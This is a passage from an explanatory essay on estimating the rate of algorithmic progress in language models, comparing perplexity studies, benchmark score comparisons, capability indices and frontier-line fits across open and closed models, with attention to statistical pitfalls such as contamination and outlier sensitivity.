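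The NeurIPS paper labels the pooled interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months as 95% in the main text but 90% in the abstract and an appendix. 90% is more likely, because a footnote gives a wider range of 0.9 to 24.6 months next to a range for the preferred equation that closely matches a 95% interval elsewhere in the paper.

Epoch AI later listed the result as 3× a year with a 95% interval of 1.5× to 64×, and explained that the wider interval came from updated data. The endpoints are the NeurIPS abstract's halving times of 22 and 2 months converted into annual rates, so the interval is probably 90%, not 95%. The upper end also depends heavily on rounding, since 1.7 months would give 133× instead of 64×.

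Epoch AI also reports that Parker Whitfill found a bug in the study's code, which "didn't change the numbers very much". Epoch AI doesn't describe the bug or say when it was found, so it is unclear whether the NeurIPS figures include the correction. Whitfill (2025) also makes a criticism that could matter more, arguing in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* that the estimated rate is biased if developers with better methods systematically choose to train on more or less data.

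The fast ends of these intervals are hard to believe, and Ho and colleagues are sceptical of them too. They arise partly because the calculation divides by β, which is small and uncertain, with a 90% interval of 0.020 to 0.050. With b at its central value of 0.038, a β of 0.020 implies that data efficiency grows 6.7× a year, while a β of 0.050 implies 2.1×. The slow ends are more informative, as they all fall between 1.4× and 2.1× a year. The study therefore supports the claim that progress was substantial better than it supports any particular rate.

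### Perplexity and open families since 2023

The study's rate may not apply to recent open families. About 80% of its models with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP. The largest Llama 1 model used 55 times the upper figure, and Llama 3.1 405B used 3,800 times that figure.

Perplexity has also become less common in developers' reports. Meta's papers on Llama 1 and Llama 2 plot the loss during training, but each curve refers to that generation's own data, so the curves aren't comparable. DeepSeek's report on V3 is more useful. It gives bits per byte on the test portion of the Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, code and other text, for four base models, meaning models before instruction tuning. Three of them appear in the previous section's table:

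| Base model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Bits per byte on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.542 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 7.8 × 10^24 | 0.638 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 0.548 |

DeepSeek-V3 nearly matched Llama 3.1 405B five months later with 11.5 times less compute, equivalent to about 350× a year. But the models come from different developers, and over such a short gap any lasting difference between the developers looks like rapid progress. By contrast, Qwen2.5 72B used about a fifth of Llama's compute but predicted the text much less well. Yet DeepSeek's report gives it a slightly higher score than Llama on the MMLU exam, 85.0% against 84.4%. One likely reason is that the developers chose different mixes of training data. More exam-like material can raise an exam score without improving predictions of the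 varied text in the Pile.

There appears to be no published annual rate that uses loss or bits per byte across successive generations of open families. Anyone with the weights could measure one, because an open-weight model's probabilities can be read off directly. The difficulty is making the comparison fair when a year of progress lowers perplexity by only about 10%. Ho and colleagues list several details of testing and training that matter as much or more:

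| Change | Effect on perplexity |
|---|---|
| Splitting text into parts of words instead of whole words, in one older network | about 30% lower |
| Adding Wikipedia and other high-quality text to the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model | from 8.27 to 5.59 on WikiText |
| Undoing WikiText's unusual spacing and punctuation before the test | about 10% lower |
| Moving through the test text in larger steps, which leaves less context for each prediction | about 10% higher |

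Many of these effects may average out over eleven years and hundreds of models, but between two generations released a year apart, any of them could equal or exceed the progress that a researcher wants to measure. Context length, the amount of preceding text that a model can use, also affects the comparison. Ho and colleagues estimate that longer contexts reduced loss each year by 10% to 60% as much as algorithmic progress did. Llama 1 could read about 2,000 tokens at a time and Llama 3.1 about 128,000, so a researcher must decide whether to give both the same short context or let the newer model use its longer one.

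Contamination, where test text appears in the training data, is harder to correct. A model that has memorised a passage predicts it well, so its low loss looks like efficiency. About 13% of the models in Ho and colleagues' dataset had trained on the test text itself. Refitting the equation to models that had trained only on the accompanying training text gave a halving time of 5.7 months, close to the original 6.1. Contamination probably affects newer families more. Llama 1 went through Wikipedia more than twice during training, so its perplexity on WikiText partly measures memorisation. Testing on text written after the newest model's training data ends would avoid this problem, but it would favour newer models, which know more about recent events.

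Instruction tuning distorts the measure in the opposite direction. It teaches a model to answer requests in a particular style, which usually makes the model worse at predicting ordinary articles and web pages. A tuned model can therefore have a higher loss than its base model even though it is far more useful. A fair comparison needs base models from both generations, which developers don't always release.

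Even a perfect comparison of base models would leave out the effects of post-training. DeepSeek-R1 was trained from DeepSeek-V3's base model, so the two have the same base-model loss, although R1 is better at reasoning. Ho told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, that the method doesn't measure progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, for which developers can tune their models.

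## Holding benchmark scores fixed: MMLU, GPQA, mathematics and code

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and a model's score is usually the percentage it gets right. Benchmarks measure post-training effects and practical skills that perplexity doesn't, and their scores don't depend on the tokenizer. Their main drawback is that each one separates better models from worse ones for only a short time.

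### The tests

MMLU has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 academic and professional subjects. GPQA Diamond has 198 much harder questions in biology, physics and chemistry, written by specialists. Questions in both tests have four options, so random guessing scores 25%.

The usual mathematics tests come from school competitions. MATH is a collection of such problems in five levels, of which Level 5 is the hardest. The AIME is an American contest whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the OTIS Mock AIME imitates it. The model has to produce the answer itself, so a model that guesses scores close to zero.

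HumanEval contains 164 short programming exercises. The model reads a description and writes a Python function, which counts as correct if it passes a set of automatic checks. SWE-bench Verified is closer to real work, with 500 problem reports from existing software projects. For each report, the model has to edit the project's code so that it passes automatic checks. Guessing scores close to zero on both benchmarks.

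The highest achievable score is often below 100%, because some questions are ambiguous or have a wrong answer in the key. In an extreme case, Epoch AI found errors in 43% of the easier problems in the first version of FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics. The best models were close to the maximum score on MMLU and HumanEval before GPT-5 came out in August 2025. Epoch AI lists OpenAI's o3 at 93% on MMLU and o4-mini at 99% on HumanEval.

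### Why only the middle of the curve is useful

Benchmark scores roughly follow an S-shaped curve when plotted against training compute on a logarithmic scale. Ho and colleagues divide this curve into three parts in their summary of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. At the bottom, models are too weak for the test and do no better than guessing. In the middle, the score rises roughly in proportion to capability. At the top, the test is so easy that better models can score almost no higher.

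Many open models still scored near or below chance on GPQA Diamond in 2024. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, reports that this was true of most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP. Llama 2 70B scored exactly 25%, the rate expected from guessing. 01.AI's Yi-1.5-34B scored 6%, probably because many of its answers were in the wrong format. Scores like these can't show whether Llama 2 was more efficient than Llama 1.

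Near the top of a benchmark's scale, small errors in the score cause large errors in the estimated compute. On a hypothetical test with no guessing floor, scores might follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve, with ten times more compute adding 12 points in the middle. A one-point error would then change the estimated compute by a factor of 1.2 at a score of 50% and by a factor of 3 at 95%.

Even in the middle of the score range, a small test gives imprecise results. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 3.6 points. Denain finds that ten times more compute adds about 12 points on this test once models pass 10^24 FLOP, so one standard error corresponds to a factor of 2 in compute. On MATH Level 5, ten times more compute adds about 17 points, but the trend is much noisier.

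### How long each test separated open models

Suppose a score is usable if it is at least 10 points above guessing and no higher than about 85%. The windows below are rough estimates under that rule:

| Benchmark | Window for open models | Open-weight models with known compute in the window |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | early 2023 to late 2024 | roughly 25 |
| GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to some time in 2025 | 9 by September 2024 |
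| MATH Level 5 | February 2024 to about early 2025 | 9 by September 2024 |
| HumanEval | about 2023 to 2024 | no count from a single evaluator |
| SWE-bench Verified | from late 2024 | no count from a single evaluator |

The two counts of nine come from Epoch AI's own test runs on models released up to September 2024. For GPQA Diamond, its table has 17 open-weight models with compute estimates, but eight scored below 35%. The other nine all came out between April and July 2024, which is too short a period to measure an annual rate, and one is a fine-tuned copy of Llama 3 70B. Later models such as DeepSeek-R1 extend the series, but many are reasoning models, which raises a separate problem.

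MMLU has the longest window and the most models, but no single evaluator tested them all. The model count combines Epoch AI's list with the families described earlier, and developers reported most of the scores. For closed models, the GPQA Diamond window lasted about two years. Epoch AI gives 35% for Anthropic's Claude 2 in July 2023 and 87% for xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025.

### MMLU: GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

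The clearest MMLU comparison is between two OpenAI models, GPT-3 from 2020 and gpt-oss-20b from August 2025. Only gpt-oss-20b has open weights. Training them took about the same compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores much higher.

Epoch AI uses this pair to estimate an annual rate. It works out how much compute an older-style model would have needed to match gpt-oss-20b, based on how MMLU scores rose with pre-training compute among OpenAI's non-reasoning models. Dividing that figure by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually used gives a total efficiency gain of about 40× to 4,000×, equivalent to about 2× to 5× a year compounded over the five years between the models.

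The two models divided their training compute very differently between parameters and tokens. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and processed about 300 billion tokens, for a total of 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP. According to OpenAI, gpt-oss-20b is a mixture-of-experts model with 20.9 billion parameters, of which 3.6 billion are active for each token. By the 6ND rule, it would have needed about 15 trillion tokens to match GPT-3's compute, roughly 50 times as many as GPT-3 processed.

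One error in this method makes progress look slower than it was. The later GPT models on the curve had better training methods as well as more compute, so the curve rises too steeply and underestimates how much extra compute an older-style model would have needed to match a newer one.

Other errors make progress look faster. GPT-3 came out a few months before MMLU, so OpenAI couldn't have prepared it for the test, whereas every later developer could. gpt-oss-20b also writes out its reasoning before it answers, which GPT-3 wasn't trained to do. It is hard to say whether these errors are larger than the ones that make progress look slower. The comparison is good evidence that the compute needed for a given MMLU score fell several-fold a year, but a single pair of models can't narrow the range much further.

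### GPQA and mathematics: the step to reasoning models

A reasoning model works through a problem at length before answering, and learns to do this mostly through reinforcement learning. In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the improvement from reasoning in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* by calculating how much more pre-training compute OpenAI's GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. They assumed that OpenAI built o1 from GPT-4o.

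They fitted an S-curve to the scores and pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models, found the point on the curve that matched o1's score, and divided the compute at that point by GPT-4o's. On GPQA Diamond, the gain was about 9×. They repeated the calculation for MATH Level 5 and the OTIS Mock AIME, and for several other pairs of models, including Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results ranged from about 1× to 100×, with a central estimate of around 10×. The extra training probably used less than 20% of the original model's compute.

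This 10× is a single step between two kinds of model, so it isn't an annual rate. It also varies by subject. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on the Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning barely helped on a creative-writing test or on GeoBench, which involves guessing where someone took a photograph.

Ho and Berg couldn't make the same estimate for open families. They had too few data points to fit a curve for Qwen or DeepSeek, and Llama had no clear reasoning model. DeepSeek-V3 would also have been a poor starting point, because its post-training already drew on R1.

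Open models without long reasoning provide a rough check on whether science and mathematics give the same answer. Epoch AI tested the 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5, from February 2024, and Qwen2, from June 2024, on both subjects. Training compute rose 2.3-fold between them. To estimate the efficiency gain, we can convert the improvement in score into compute using Denain's slopes, then divide by 2.3:

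| Benchmark | Qwen1.5 72B | Qwen2 72B | Points per tenfold compute | Estimated gain in four months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 29% | 38% | 12 | 10^(9/12) ÷ 2.3 ≈ 2.4× |
| MATH Level 5 | 19% | 43% | 17 | 10^(24/17) ÷ 2.3 ≈ 11× |

The models and the compute are the same in both rows, yet the gain in mathematics is more than four times as large. Extended to a full year, the figures would be 14× for GPQA and over 1,000× for mathematics, and neither is believable as a general rate. Alibaba probably improved Qwen's mathematics training specifically between the two releases. The GPQA figure is also very uncertain because Qwen1.5 scored close to what random guessing would achieve. Both figures rely on slopes estimated from many developers' models, and the slopes for Qwen alone may differ.

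Differences between developers can be larger still. DeepSeek-V2 scored 42% on GPQA Diamond in May 2024 after 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B got the same score in June after 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP. An estimate based only on these two models would show the compute needed for a score of 42% rising 18-fold in five weeks.

### Code

No one seems to have published this kind of comparison for code, using two open models with known training compute to estimate an annual rate of algorithmic progress.

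HumanEval is too easy for recent models, while SWE-bench Verified is too hard for most early ones. SWE-bench Verified scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that lets a model open files, run checks and try again, so a better scaffold can raise the score without any change to the model. Ho and colleagues exclude systems with specialised scaffolds from their index, partly because those systems rarely have scores on enough other tests.

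Scores on a single coding benchmark also depend on developers' priorities. Ho and colleagues find that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its results on other tests would predict, while Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. The pattern tended to reverse on GeoBench, where Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. A rate of algorithmic progress based only on SWE-bench Verified would partly measure how much each developer prioritized programming.

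Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* points to a similar problem with trends over time. Three of its four measures showed acceleration, and these mostly cover programming and mathematics, which developers have targeted and computers can mark automatically. The fourth, based on a coding test called WeirdML V2 that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. But that test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

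### Training on the test format

Developers can teach a model to do well on a type of test without showing it any of the actual questions, for example by adding thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions to the training data. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They gave older and newer models the same additional training on relevant practice questions before testing them. The newer models' advantage at equal compute then largely disappeared on MMLU and on GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic problems.

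Training on questions like those in a benchmark makes measured progress look faster, because newer models have usually had more of this training. The measured rate still shows how much less compute a developer needs to reach a given MMLU score, but it is misleading as a measure of general ability. Epoch AI thinks that tuning models to benchmarks inflates estimates of progress, but probably not by much, because the improvements carry over to other tasks to some extent.

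### Contamination

Benchmark questions, like test articles, can contaminate training data. Newer models are more exposed because a published test has had more time to spread across the internet. A commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the post's estimate may be too high for this reason, though the effect is probably small.

But a small amount of contamination can matter when the models are close together. On GPQA Diamond, an extra 3.6 points, or only about seven questions, is equivalent to doubling the training compute. If a new model had memorised seven answers that it would otherwise have got wrong, its apparent efficiency gain would double, and so would the annual rate if the models were released a year apart.

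### Prompts, formats and tuned versions

Test conditions can make progress look larger or smaller than it was. Evaluators differ in whether they show the model a few worked examples first, and in whether they test the base model or the instruction-tuned one. Comparing an old base model with a new tuned one usually exaggerates progress, as does requiring a strict answer format that older models fail to follow. A badly chosen prompt for the newer model would understate progress.

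Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B show how much a score can change without more pre-training. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both, but in its tests of the tuned versions, the score rose from 38% to 45% on GPQA Diamond and from 22% to 39% on MATH Level 5. At Denain's slopes, these improvements equal compute gains of about 4× and 10×. Post-training is the most likely cause of most of the difference, but Epoch AI also ran the two models through different providers on MATH and with different randomness settings.

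Using a single evaluator reduces inconsistencies but doesn't remove them all. Epoch AI's compute table lists OpenAI's o1-preview at 70% on GPQA Diamond, while its list of recent progress has the same model at 50%. A 20-point difference corresponds to a more than 40-fold difference in compute. Such conflicts seem unusual. Epoch AI compared developers' own GPQA Diamond scores with its independent runs and found that most agreed closely, so developers' figures are a reasonable substitute when nobody else has tested a model.

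### Computation while answering

Reasoning models do better partly because they spend more computation on each answer, which their training compute doesn't include. Claude 3.7 Sonnet can answer with or without extended thinking, which helps separate this effect from that of training. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half of its gain over Claude 3.5 Sonnet to training and half to longer thinking. The two factors multiply, so if the total gain is 10×, each half would be about 3×. This split doesn't fully separate the two, because even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor. Turning it on multiplies the number by another 10 to 20.

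Sorting models into reasoning and non-reasoning ones doesn't solve the problem. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, found that gpt-oss-120b, the larger version of gpt-oss-20b, used 21 million tokens on its set of benchmarks. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its high setting, used four times as many. Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, also used more than gpt-oss-120b, even though it isn't a reasoning model.

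Adding the answering compute to the training compute wouldn't help either. With 5.1 billion active parameters and two operations per parameter for each token, gpt-oss-120b needed about 2 × 10^17 FLOP to write those 21 million tokens. Training even the smaller gpt-oss-20b took over a million times more compute. A fairer comparison would give both models a similar number of tokens per answer.

Leaving out the compute used to answer questions makes newer models look more efficient, but people disagree about whether this is an error. In reply to a similar objection, *Catch up algorithmic progress* argues that reasoning training is algorithmic progress, just as the transformer was. It concedes that the comparison may be improper if models are trading training compute for answering compute. As with teacher models, the right choice depends on whether the rate is meant to predict who can reach a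 given score or to measure improvements in training methods.

### Joining short-lived tests into one index

A capability index combines many tests of different difficulty, so it can compare models over a longer period than a single test can. If one group of models has scores on MMLU and GPQA Diamond, and a later group has scores on GPQA Diamond and FrontierMath, the index can use GPQA Diamond to place both groups on one scale.

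The Epoch Capabilities Index uses a method that Ho and colleagues describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They give each model m a capability C, and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. A high slope α means that the score rises quickly as capability increases, so the benchmark distinguishes models only within a narrow window of capability. On the paper's scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. For an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the equation gives scores of 23% for GPT-4 and 88% for GPT-5.

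Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. These scores cover about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, because most models have results on just a few benchmarks. They left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1.

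The live index covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models. Epoch AI rescales the scores so that guessing counts as zero and the highest achievable score counts as one. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so Llama 3.1 405B's 51% becomes about 35%. If a model has several results on one benchmark, including results from different amounts of thinking, Epoch AI keeps the highest. A reasoning model's position therefore usually reflects its longer answers, which take more compute.

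Combining benchmarks reduces the effect of any one test but doesn't remove biases that many tests share. Ho and colleagues think their selection leans towards mathematics and reasoning. A single capability number also hides whether a model is better at code or at images. The newest benchmarks are hard to place because most models still score near zero on them, which probably makes them look more difficult than they are. Epoch AI has extended the index back to December 2021 but advises caution with estimates from before 2023. All of these problems also affect the rates of algorithmic progress that researchers derive from such indices.

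Ho and colleagues also tested whether developers' attention to particular benchmarks distorts the capability estimates. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported a score on it. They then estimated models' capabilities separately from nine such benchmarks and from ten others. The estimates from the optimized-for group were 0.12 units higher on average, equivalent to about two to three months of progress at the frontier. To check whether this could be chance, they repeatedly divided the benchmarks into random groups and measured the difference each time. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, so the effect was not statistically significant.

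This result is only mildly reassuring about the tests in this section. To keep the two groups similar in difficulty, Ho and colleagues used only benchmarks created in 2024 or later, which excludes MMLU, GPQA Diamond and MATH. With so few benchmarks, the test could also have missed a real effect. A difference of 0.12 units is small compared with the progress of recent years, but at the paper's average slope for converting capability into compute, it is equivalent to a factor of 2 in compute.

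## Fitting a line through the cheapest models at each score

The simplest way to turn scores into an annual rate is to compare the training compute of an older and a newer model that perform about equally. Qwen2.5-72B, released in September 2024, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released in April 2025, are a good pair from Alibaba's Qwen family. The newer one is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, about 3.3 billion of which are active for each token.

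Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares the two in *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, from December 2025. He uses the 6ND rule and adds 10% to each model for post-training:

Qwen2.5-72B: 1.1 × 6 × 72 × 10^9 × 18 × 10^12 ≈ 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP
Qwen3-30B-A3B: 1.1 × 6 × 3.3 × 10^9 × 36 × 10^12 ≈ 7.8 × 10^23 FLOP

The newer model took 11 times less compute, and Scher puts the gap between the releases at 7.5 months. The annual rate is therefore 11^(12/7.5), or about 46×. Rounding the ratio down to 10 lowers the rate to 40×.

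Because the gap is shorter than a year, annualising magnifies any error in the ratio. A twofold error in the ratio becomes a threefold error (2^1.6) in the annual rate. The rate would be 15× a year if the true ratio were 5.5, and about 140× if it were 22.

The base versions of the two models score about equally, so the elevenfold gain is a reasonable estimate for pre-training. Among the tuned versions, Qwen3-30B-A3B with thinking switched on clearly beats Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, so a model trained with even less compute might have matched the older one. But the newer model also generates far more text before it answers. On the test suite that Scher uses, it produced around 60 million tokens, compared with 8.5 million for the older model. He estimates that running the tests cost about $38 for the newer model and $3.40 for the older one.

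According to Alibaba's technical report on Qwen3, the tuned version of Qwen3-30B-A3B also learned from larger Qwen3 models during post-training. The largest of these has 22 billion active parameters, and pre-training it on 36 trillion tokens took about 4.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Adding that to the smaller model's compute would shrink the elevenfold gain to about 1.5×. Comparing the base models mostly avoids this problem because the distillation came after pre-training, though Alibaba also used Qwen2.5 models to write some of Qwen3's pre-training text.

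Other pairs give very different answers. Between Llama 2 70B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gain was less than 1.2× in a year.

### From a pair to a line

A line through several models should depend less on any one of them. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Choose a score, such as 40 on a capability index.
2. List every model that reaches or exceeds it, with its release date and training compute.
3. Go through the list in order of release. Keep the first model, and after that keep only models that used less compute than every model before them.
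4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of compute against release date for the models that remain. The slope gives the rate of progress in orders of magnitude per year.
5. Repeat this at other scores and combine the slopes.

The models that survive the third step are the efficiency frontier at that score. Suppose that five invented models reach a score of 40:

| Release | Training compute (FLOP) | On the frontier? |
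|---|---|---|
| January | 10 × 10^24 | yes |
| April | 20 × 10^24 | no |
| July | 3 × 10^24 | yes |
| October | 5 × 10^24 | no |
| January, a year later | 1 × 10^24 | yes |

The line through the three frontier models falls by one order of magnitude in a year, so the annual rate is 10×.

Scher applied this procedure to models from 2023 to 2025, both open and closed. The scores came from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time was an equally weighted average of ten tests. The compute figures came from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections of his own, and he used only those labelled Confident or Likely. He drew a line at every fifth point on the index:

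| Score | Models that reach it | Models on the frontier | Period they cover | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16× |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70× |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11× |
| 20 | 51 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9× |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210× |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17× |
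| 35 | 30 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26× |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16× |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000× |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 2× |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 11× |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | August to September 2025 | 6× |
| 65 | 2 | 1 | September 2025 | none |

The median rate is 16× a year. Scher also calculates a weighted mean of 57×, which he rounds to 60× in his title. He averages the slopes rather than the annual rates, which is sensible because a plain average of the annual rates would be about 2,500×, nearly all of it from the line at 45.

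Even the weighted mean of the slopes depends heavily on the line at a score of 45. Scher used his own judgement to set the weights, which run from 5 to 9 for scores up to 45 and are zero above that. If we drop the line at 45 and keep the other weights, the mean falls from 57× to 25× while the median barely moves, so most of the difference between his two headline numbers comes from that one score.

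The line for a score of 45 starts with xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same score with far less estimated compute. xAI had used much more compute than Anthropic needed, and as Scher acknowledges, algorithms did not improve by an order of magnitude in that week.

The slow rate at a score of 50 is no more reliable. It comes from two models released five weeks apart, and its slope implies that their compute estimates differ by only about 7%. An error of that size in either estimate could remove the apparent progress.

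The twelve rates are also not fully independent, because some of the lines share the same models. GPT-4 is the first model on the lines at scores of 5, 10, 15 and 20, because the dataset has no weaker early models with both a score and a compute estimate. It scored 21.5, so it is a fair starting point for the line at 20 but much too capable for the line at 5. The lines at 30, 35, 40, 45 and 50 all end on 10 September 2025, probably with the same model. An unusually low compute estimate for that model would make all five lines too steep.

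### Removing one model at a time

To see how much single models matter, Scher removed each frontier model in turn, worked out the new frontier and fitted the line again. Working out the frontier again is necessary because a model that was not a record low before may become one when a cheaper model disappears. The slopes below are in orders of magnitude per year:

| Score | Models on the frontier | Slope with all models | Lowest slope with one removed | Highest slope with one removed |
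|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 1.35 |
| 10 | 3 | 1.85 | 0.06 | 7.01 |
| 15 | 6 | 1.04 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| 20 | 8 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 1.52 |
| 25 | 7 | 2.32 | 1.70 | 2.50 |
| 30 | 5 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.41 |
| 35 | 5 | 1.41 | 1.33 | 3.98 |
| 40 | 6 | 1.22 | 0.93 | 4.22 |
| 45 | 6 | 4.48 | 3.52 | 5.32 |

At a score of 10, removing one model can change the annual rate from 70× to either 1.15× or about 10 million×. The frontier there is GPT-4, a model from 18 July 2023 (the day Meta released Llama 2) and a model from April 2024. Without GPT-4, the two remaining models are nine months apart and used almost the same compute, so the slope is 0.06, or 1.15× a year. The slope of 7, or 10 million× a year, apparently comes from removing the April 2024 model, which leaves a fall in compute of about 250-fold in the four months after GPT-4. Most of that fall reflects how much more capable GPT-4 was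 than the July 2023 model, which only just scored 10.

Scher concludes that outliers are not the main reason for his fast rates, since most of the lowest slopes are still high. The table partly supports this. Except at a score of 10, removing any single model leaves the rate at about 8× a year or higher, well above the often-quoted 3×. But the test removes a model from only one line at a time, so it can't show the effect of a bad estimate that several lines share. It also can't detect an error common to all the newer models, such as scores raised by training on the test format.

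Changing which compute estimates to accept has a larger effect on the median than on the weighted mean:

| Compute estimates included | Median | Weighted mean |
|---|---|---|
| Confident only | 13× | 47× |
| Confident and Likely | 16× | 57× |
| All | 70× | 55× |

The third row includes xAI's Grok 4, whose compute estimate is less certain. Grok 4 becomes the first model on the lines for scores of 50 and above, and the rate at 50 rises to 2.65 × 10^16 a year. The weighted mean doesn't reflect this because those lines have zero weight.

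### Record lows without progress

A frontier line can't slope upwards, since every model on it used less compute than the one before, so the method shows progress even when there is none. If ten models with the same score came out in random order of compute, on average about three would set a record low for compute, counting the first (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/10 ≈ 2.9). With 50 models, the expected number of records is 4.5. Scher's lines for scores up to 45 have three to eight models each, and chance alone would produce about three to five.

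So the number of records is weak evidence, and the size of the fall matters more. The line at 20 is probably the most informative, because it has the most frontier models, covers 28 months and starts from a model that scored close to 20. Compute falls about 150-fold along this line, or about 9× a year. Part of that fall could reflect differences between developers, which are large at any one time. Nemotron-4 340B, for example, used 18 times as much compute as DeepSeek-V2. If GPT-4 was as inefficient for its time as Nemotron-4, and the last model on the line was as efficient as DeepSeek-V2, removing that 18-fold difference would leave a gain of about 8-fold, or 2.5× a year. This reading is deliberately pessimistic, but it shows how far the 9× rate could fall even if the compute estimates are correct.

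Errors in those estimates push the rate upwards too. A model is likely to become a record low and set the trend if a database lists too little compute for it, whereas a model listed with too much usually drops out of the analysis unless it was the first to reach the score. An early version of Scher's analysis gave rates of around 200× a year, partly because of wrong estimates for two models, Qwen3-Omni-30B-A3B and Aya Expanse 8B. He corrected these by hand after noticing their influence, but smaller errors are harder to notice.

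Some features of the method make progress look slower. A model that scores 29 with little compute counts only as having reached 25, so the line for 25 doesn't reflect its extra ability. Many closed models are also missing because nobody has a good estimate of their compute. The line is too shallow if a missing model reached the score with less compute than any model in the data, but too steep if the missing model came first and already needed little compute.

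### Narrow ranges instead of thresholds

Ho and colleagues use a similar procedure in an appendix to *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, but they use their own capability scale and compare models within a range 0.3 units wide instead of accepting every model above a threshold. They start from the first model in the range whose training compute is known, keep each later model that sets a new low for compute, and fit a line if at least three models qualify.

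| Capability range | Models | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 1.1 | 12 | 5× |
| 0.9 to 1.2 | 11 | 3× |
| 1.2 to 1.5 | 9 | 400× |
| 1.3 to 1.6 | 7 | 300× |
| 1.4 to 1.7 | 12 | 10× |
| 1.7 to 2.0 | 10 | 40× |
| 1.8 to 2.1 | 8 | 20× |
| 1.9 to 2.2 | 9 | 10× |
| 2.0 to 2.3 | 8 | 2× |
| 2.1 to 2.4 | 6 | 2× |

The median is about 10× a year, but the ranges overlap so much that at most four are separate from one another. The rates of 400× and 300× come from ranges that share two thirds of their width, so they are almost a single result. The rates also show no clear trend with capability. The slowest are at the top of the scale, whereas Scher's steepest line is near the top of his.

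An upper limit excludes models that are much too strong, such as GPT-4 on Scher's line at 5, but the remaining models can still differ in capability. At the paper's average conversion between capability and compute, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to about a factor of six in training compute. Models trained with less compute will tend to sit near the bottom of a range, so some of the measured fall in compute reflects lower capability.

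Ho and colleagues also reversed the method, holding compute roughly constant and measuring how fast the best capability rose. They compared models whose compute was within a factor of √2 of a reference value. Across 19 compute levels, the increase ranged from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year, with a median of about 0.4. By the same conversion, 0.4 units equals a compute gain of about 10×, which agrees with the median in the table. This agreement is only mild support, since both results use the same models and compute estimates.

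They consider these direct estimates less reliable than their main ones, and comparing Grok 4 with GPT-5 shows why. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly, and by their estimate used about a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold reduction every month would compound to an annual rate of 5^12, or about 244 million. The fivefold estimate may well be right, but it mostly reflects differences between xAI and OpenAI in the summer of 2025.

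Scher disagrees with their decision to put the direct method in an appendix. He points out that their preferred method depends on only 12 models from three Llama generations, while the direct method can use many more. His criticism of the preferred method is fair, but extra models do not help the direct method much when only a handful of record lows in training compute determine each line.

Scher also objects to their exclusion of distilled models, because developers who are catching up will normally use existing models as teachers. They can do this only while they have access to stronger models. He notes a report that Anthropic cut off OpenAI employees' access to Claude, and similar restrictions could make catching up slower than past data suggest.

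### The argument over outliers

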